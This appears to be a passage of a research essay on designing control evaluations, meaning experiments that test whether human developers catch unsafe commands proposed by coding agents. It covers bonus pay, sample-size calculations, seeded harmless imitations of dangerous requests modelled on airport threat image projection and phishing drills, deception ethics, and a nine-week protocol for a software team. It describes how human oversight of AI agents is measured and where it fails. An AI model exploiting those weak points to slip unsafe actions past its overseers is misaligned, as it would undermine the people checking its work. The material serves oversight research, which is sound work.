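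One remedy, suggested by the second group's instructions, is to tell participants truthfully that honest answers pay best and to offer the formula to anyone who asks. Enke and colleagues used a simpler rule for their probability questions, paying students whose answers were within two percentage points of the correct one. A study can also infer how suspicious people are from the actions they block, without asking them.

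### How many participants?

The number of participants depends mainly on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose each person sees one seeded event, a harmless imitation of an unsafe action, as in Anthropic's test. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be the detection rates in two groups. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs about

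*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*D*₁(1 − *D*₁) + *D*₂(1 − *D*₂)] / (*D*₂ − *D*₁)²

people. The table starts with Anthropic's 13.6% and uses the rates of 20% and 27% from the earlier illustration of what stakes might do.

| Detection rates compared | People per group |
|---|---|
| 13.6% and 20% | 532 |
| 13.6% and 27% | 138 |
| 20% and 27% | 572 |
| 50% and 56.4% | 950 |

If an ordinary bonus raised detection to 20% and a very large one raised it to 27%, the second increase would be harder to establish and would require 572 people in each of three groups, or 1,716 in total. Testing both increases also raises the risk of a false positive. Halving the permitted risk for each test to 2.5% raises the requirement to about 693 people per group, or 2,079 in total. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, split equally into three groups, could reliably have revealed a rise to about 22% but not to 20%.

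The last row matters because Anthropic's testers had no instructions to look for dangerous commands. If such instructions raised detection to 50% in the flat-pay group, finding an improvement of 6.4 percentage points would take 950 people per group instead of 532. A pilot study with the final instructions would give a better baseline than 13.6%.

Showing each person several seeded events reduces the number of people needed, but by less if each person's results tend to be alike. If *n* people are needed with one event each, then *n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]/*m* are needed with *m* events each, where *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are. It is zero if catching one event doesn't help predict whether the same person will catch the next, and one if each person catches either all of them or none. With five events and a *ρ* of 0.2, the number needed per group falls from 532 to 192. With a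 *ρ* of 0.5, it falls only to 320. Anthropic's test showed each tester only one event, so its results can't be used to estimate *ρ*.

Showing each participant several events also changes the task. Five events in 100 actions is probably far more than a developer sees at work, and a participant who catches the first will expect others. One solution is to analyse everyone's first event separately, since no earlier event has alerted them, and use the later events to study how detection changes. The events should appear at random points, with the same spread in every group, because the detection rate in Anthropic's test fell sharply as sessions went on. Measuring false alarms needs no extra participants, since everyone reviews dozens of safe actions.

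The groups can differ in size. *So You Want to Run an Experiment, Now What?* (List, Sadoff and Wagner, 2010) offers rules of thumb for choosing group sizes. When one group costs more per person, a standard rule is to multiply the size of the cheaper group by the square root of the cost ratio, relative to the other group. If a participant costs $15 on flat pay and $215 with the very large bonus, the flat-pay group should be about 3.8 times as large. Groups of 460 and 122 would then be about as informative as two groups of 192, and would cost about $33,000 instead of $44,000.

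The report should give the change at each step up in pay, with its margin of error. With 532 people per group, a measured rise from 13.6% to 20% would be compatible with a true improvement of about 2 to 11 percentage points. The report should also give the changes in false alarms and in time per action, so that readers can tell whether participants judged the actions better or only became more suspicious.

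### Checking that participants know what they can earn

A bonus can't affect people who misunderstand or forget it. Yet only five of the 97 studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed discuss how the researchers told participants about their pay. One of the five included a question about the reward in its comprehension test. In another, the researchers told people that at least the best half would receive a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone. Participants who hear about such tricks have less reason to believe the next offer, which is a problem for an oversight study that depends on people believing they could earn a very large bonus.

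Holstein and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check twice. In a comparison of pay levels, such a check could make the groups differ, because flat pay is easier to understand than a rule with rewards and deductions. The check would exclude more careless readers from the bonus groups, and the bonus would appear to improve detection. It would be safer to test everyone on all the payment rules before assigning those who pass to groups.

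At the end, participants should also report how much they were offered for catching an unsafe action and whether they expected to receive the money. The main result should include everyone, because participants who remember the amount correctly may be more attentive in general, and comparing only them would be misleading. Reminding participants of the bonus at every decision, as in the film experiments, would be unlike real work, so one reminder just before the task, as in Nairobi, is a reasonable compromise. The bonus should arrive promptly, because workers in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment made less effort when payment was two or four weeks away.

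Kaur and colleagues divide payment design into five steps. Researchers identify the purpose of the payment, set the base pay, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the payment, and consider how it may have affected the results. Their reporting template covers the first three steps. The table shows the template filled in for the example used here.

| Item in the template | Example |
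|---|---|
| Purpose | To measure how detection changes with the stakes |
| Base pay and the reason for it | $15 for an hour, set after a pilot study |
| Maximum bonus | None, $10 or $1,000, assigned at random |
| Measure of performance | Unsafe actions caught and safe actions blocked |
| How performance determines pay | $2 per catch minus 20 cents per false alarm, or 100 times both amounts |
| What participants received | Average and median total pay, and average and median bonus |

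For an oversight study, the last row should give separate figures for each group. The write-up should also include the exact wording of the offer, the share of participants who remembered it, and the number who left after hearing it. Without those details, a reader who sees that a $1,000 bonus made no difference can't tell whether money fails to improve oversight or participants never took the offer seriously.

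## How can a test make danger believable without causing harm?

The simplest way to make people believe in a danger is to test them where it already exists and add only harmless imitations of it. Airports and corporate security departments have long tested their staff this way during ordinary work. A control evaluation, which tests whether the people and tools around an AI system would stop it from causing harm, can use the same method.

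### Fictional bombs in real bags

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software sometimes adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a threat. A message then tells her whether she found a fictional threat, missed one, or raised an alarm about a bag with no fictional threat (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). She can't tell in advance which threats are fictional, so she has to treat them all as real.

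Airports usually add fictional threats to the X-ray images of between 1% and 4% of bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these fictional threats, which 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The system measured the detection rate but not sensitivity, meaning how well screeners distinguished threats from harmless bags. Measuring sensitivity also requires a false alarm rate, and the system had no usable one because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

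The study also included 1,184 covert tests with real prohibited items. Screeners whose detection of fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fictional ones. Seeded events may therefore correctly show who performs better but overstate how many real dangers people catch.

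Unrealistic images explain a little of this gap. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports an experiment in which 83 screeners spotted a threat more easily if it lay at an odd angle to everything else. About one image in six had this flaw, but removing it would have raised the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered more. Detection was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out uncluttered bags, which a real attacker would probably avoid. Similarly, a command to delete a database stands out much more while an agent is adjusting a page layout than while it is reorganising the database.

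Nearly every bomb screeners see is fictional, so when they learn that the system has not added a threat, they may assume the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason. Detection of fictional threats rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the pictures.

### Imitation phishing

Phishing messages are meant to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In a phishing exercise, a company sends its staff imitations that link to a harmless page, which often explains the trick. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022) studied 14,773 employees of one company who received such messages among their normal email over 15 months. The researchers counted how many clicked, entered a password or enabled a program hidden in an attachment, and how many reported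 the message.

These counts depend heavily on the message. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* describes a study of healthcare workers in which failure rates ranged from 1.8% to 30% across messages. A company could therefore appear to improve by sending messages that are easier to spot. A missing response is also hard to interpret. *Simulated Stress* (Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2024) found that at a manufacturer with more than 16,000 employees, 27% clicked and 18% reported the message. The other 55% may have recognised it and ignored it, or never seen it. Approval prompts avoid this ambiguity because the agent waits for an answer.

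Training people after a mistake can backfire. In the study by Lain and colleagues, the company sent employees who made a mistake to a voluntary training page, and they became more likely to fall for later phishing messages. The researchers suggest that the page may have given them a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. But employees who used the new reporting button alerted the company to hundreds of real phishing campaigns it had not seen before.

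### A prompt that runs nothing

An approval prompt is easy to fake because the text on the screen is separate from the command behind it. In its test, Anthropic changed only the text. But if this were done on a participant's own project and her click still let the original command run, she would be approving something she had never seen.

A safer design shows the participant a dangerous request that isn't connected to any command. When the agent asks to run something, the test program holds that request and shows a prewritten dangerous one instead. The program logs the participant's answer without running anything, then shows her the original request, which she approves or refuses as usual. The program should have no access to the live system, so that a programming mistake can't turn the imitation into a real command. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026)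 includes a checklist for researchers to document such boundaries and state what their test does not reproduce.

Even if the prompt doesn't run anything, the participant's reaction can do real damage. A developer who sees a request to delete a live database might cancel passwords or wake a colleague. One who approves the request and then realises what they approved might shut the database down to save it. Someone who knows about the test must be reachable at all times and reveal the test as soon as a participant takes emergency steps.

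Researchers also need to include some unusual but harmless requests, such as deleting a temporary folder. Otherwise, participants could pass the test by blocking anything odd. Before the study, developers who won't take part can rate whether each request looks like something the agent would write at that point in its work.

### Which projects, which people and how long?

Participants' own projects make the danger most believable, because the damage would be real and they know what they could lose. Projects supplied by researchers expose everyone to the same dangers and spare companies from sharing confidential code. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), for example, had participants oversee a coding agent on three supplied tasks of 15 minutes each, for $40 in gift cards or credit. That format suits a comparison of two interfaces, but participants have little to lose. One compromise is to write a standard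 set of dangerous requests and fill in the names of each participant's own files and databases.

The participants should resemble the people who will do the job. Crowd workers may be suitable for testing oversight of a shopping assistant, but many wouldn't understand a command that changes a cloud server. Finding real developers online takes care. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, received 583 responses to a survey for users of coding agents and kept 203. They kept 79 of 91 from Prolific, a site for recruiting paid participants, but only 124 of 492 from social media and referrals. In five responses, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model.

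Researchers also can't identify careful approvers by asking people how carefully they review code. Of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

Sessions should last long enough for attention to fade. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), performance on tasks with rare targets often drops within 30 minutes, and one study of airport screeners found a drop after ten minutes when the workload was high. A study with a 15-minute task might therefore measure people at their best. Testing people over several weeks of normal work solves this problem and gives them time to stop thinking about the study.

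### The cost of rare dangers

Seeded events should be rare, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. But the rarer the events are, the more harmless prompts each participant has to review. The example in the previous section needed 532 people per group, each seeing one dangerous request, to detect a rise from 13.6% to 20%. The table applies this example to two groups, with each participant answering 50 prompts a day.

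| Share of prompts that are seeded dangers | Prompts per participant | Working days | Prompts in the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39%, as in Yan's study | About 3 | Less than 1 | About 2,700 |
| 2.9%, as at the European airport | About 34 | Less than 1 | About 37,000 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 4 | About 213,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | About 1.1 million |

Developers answer a million prompts in the course of their own work, just as screeners would have checked the airport's bags without the test. No researcher could pay people to answer that many in a laboratory.

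How far several dangerous requests per person would reduce the number of people needed depends on *ρ*, the likeness of one person's results. The airport data give a rough estimate of *ρ* for screeners. Buser and colleagues calculate reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects lasting differences in ability and not chance. If *r*₁ is the reliability of a single event, the reliability of *k* events is

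*r*ₖ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁).

On average, screeners had to see 125 fictional threats before their scores reached a reliability of 0.7. That makes *r*₁ about 0.02, and for yes-or-no results this is the same quantity as *ρ*. If each person sees five events and *ρ* is 0.02, about 115 people per group could replace the 532. Developers probably differ more from one another than screeners do, because screeners have all passed the same certification, so a study should plan for a higher *ρ*.

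The right share of dangerous requests in a test also depends on which prompts people see. In Claude Code's auto mode, the program returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Prompts that reach the user this way are probably riskier than average, so a test of them could reasonably include a higher share of dangerous requests.

### Is it acceptable to deceive participants?

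Experimental economists largely forbid lying to participants. They treat participants' trust as a resource that all researchers share, since people who learn they were lied to in one study have less reason to believe what they are told in the next. Economists are generally more willing to accept withholding information, such as the purpose of a study, than making false statements.

Psychologists and security researchers often allow deception if they explain it to participants afterwards (debriefing). They use it because some situations are too dangerous to create, and because people behave differently if they know what a study is measuring. The researchers who pretended to shock mice and those who posed as a start-up probably couldn't have observed the same behaviour without it. But participants can't refuse a deception they learn about only afterwards, and some scholars think deception in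 research is never justified.

Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) argue in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that deception in security research can be justified if no less deceptive method would work, the study is valuable enough, and bystanders face little or no harm. Testing developers without their knowledge would often fail the first condition, because researchers can ask them to consent in advance to unannounced tests.

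Airport screeners already work this way, knowing that they will be tested but not when. The company in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) likewise told employees that imitation phishing was part of their training. CREST, a British centre for security research, advises companies not to run phishing exercises in secret, because staff may feel watched and come to see the security team as an enemy. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) went further and told participants that its phishing messages were fictional, which avoids deceiving them about the danger but also gives them no reason to believe in it.

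Advance consent may still make people unusually careful. That effect should fade over several weeks, and researchers can check this by comparing early and late events. Participants may also dismiss a dangerous request as a test. If one real request in a thousand is dangerous and researchers add five dangerous imitations per thousand, only one dangerous-looking request in six is real. Even so, blocking a request takes about a minute, which is well worth it for a one in six chance of saving a database. Reading each request also protects the participant as much as before, because the tests don't change the number of real dangers.

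### Stress and punishment

Phishing exercises can upset people who fail them. Schöps and colleagues studied an unannounced campaign in which 408 employees answered a questionnaire immediately after clicking on the phishing message or reporting it. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who clicked rated their stress at 5.4 on average, compared with 3.4 for those who reported the message. Those who clicked were also less confident that they could recognise phishing, and one wrote, "I now feel worthless within the company".

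The average effect seems milder than that comment suggests. Employees who clicked were about as stressed after the test as on a normal working day, which they rated at 5.5, whereas those who reported the message were less stressed than usual. Much of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect relief at passing. Most people who answered the written questions thought the exercise was effective. But only about 5% of those who clicked or reported filled in the questionnaire, and the most upset employees may not have wanted to.

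An employer who punishes people for failing a test makes the harm much worse. CREST warns that punishment is unfair and can cause stress and distrust. It would also affect much of the workforce, since 56% of healthcare workers in a study described by Expert Insights failed at least one phishing test. Even so, some airports reward or penalise screeners according to how many fictional threats they find.

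A short test is also a poor basis for judging individuals. If developers are as alike as the screeners were, only about 9% of the variation in their scores after five seeded requests would reflect lasting differences between them, so a low score would be mostly bad luck. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when results have consequences for individuals. Reaching that level took an average of 214 fictional threats.

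Protecting participants from their employer removes one real stake, because they no longer risk their jobs by missing a seeded request. The test then measures how carefully they protect the project and the people who depend on it. Studying the fear of dismissal would require another method, since threatening people's jobs for a study would be hard to justify.

Ethical review should cover colleagues and customers as well as participants, because they could suffer if someone reacts to a false emergency. Some researchers, such as Yan, have had no ethics board to consult. Schöps and colleagues had none either, and instead got approval from the company's employee representatives and data protection teams. Xiao and colleagues point out that ethical approval doesn't settle legal questions, so researchers who plan to deceive participants or others should also consult a lawyer.

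### A protocol for a software team

The following plan is for a department of 40 developers who use a coding agent and approve its commands themselves. It compares how well the same people catch dangerous requests when a mistake could do real damage and when it could not.

1. **Approval.** An ethics board, employee representatives, the data protection officer and a lawyer review the plan. The company agrees in writing that it will receive only department-wide results and won't use the study to assess anyone.
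2. **Recruitment.** Outside researchers invite all the developers, and managers don't learn who accepts. Every participant receives the same fee, whatever she catches.
3. **Consent.** Participants learn that for nine weeks they will sometimes see requests the agent didn't make, that answering these runs nothing, and that all other requests are real. They can leave at any time without giving a reason.
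4. **Settings.** No seeded requests appear in the first week, so that participants can get used to the arrangement. For the next eight weeks, each participant spends four weeks in her normal working environment and four in a disposable copy that can't reach live systems, in random order. She always knows which one she is using. The company keeps its usual backups and safeguards.
5. **Seeded requests.** Each participant sees ten dangerous requests and ten unusual but harmless ones, half in each setting. They appear at random times, including late in long sessions, but never during an outage. At 50 prompts a day, dangerous imitations make up about 0.5% of what she reviews.
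6. **Measurement.** The program records every answer and how long the request was on the screen. Researchers compare detection rates, false alarm rates and reading times between the two settings.
7. **Safety.** A researcher and the company's security lead are on call. They reveal a test immediately if a participant reports it or starts an emergency response. Participants can pause the tests without telling their manager.
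8. **Belief check.** Participants answer questions about the danger halfway through and again before the debriefing.
9. **Debriefing.** A researcher meets each participant privately, shows her the seeded requests and her answers, and explains how often others missed them. She can withdraw her data.

If all 40 developers take part, together they will see 200 dangerous requests in each setting. By the formula in the previous section, that is enough to detect a rise from 13.6% to about 25%, or from 50% to about 64%. To detect a smaller effect, several companies would need to run the same protocol and combine their results.

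The belief check needs two kinds of question. The first is about the setting, such as "If you had approved a command to delete the main database last week, how likely is it that data would have been lost?" Participants answer from 0% to 100%, once for the normal environment and once for the copy. If the two answers are about the same, the study hasn't created a difference in stakes, so similar detection rates would not show that stakes don't matter.

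Researchers ask the second kind of question, about particular requests, only at the end. They show each participant some of the real and seeded requests she answered, without saying which is which, and ask what she thought at the time.

| What she says about a dangerous request she approved | Likely reason she missed it |
|---|---|
| She doesn't remember it | She didn't read it closely |
| She remembers it and thought it was safe | She didn't recognise the danger |
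| She saw the danger but thought it was a test | She didn't believe the danger was real |
| She saw the danger and thought it was real | Something else mattered more, such as a deadline |

These answers are only a rough guide, because people forget, and someone who made a mistake may prefer to say she suspected a test. The main result should therefore include every participant, whatever they say they believed.

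On the last day, the researchers tell the whole department that the tests have ended and that every request from then on is real. Otherwise, a developer might mistake a dangerous request for a test. Two weeks later, the researchers ask participants about their stress and their confidence in checking the agent's work, and offer another conversation to anyone the study has left worried.
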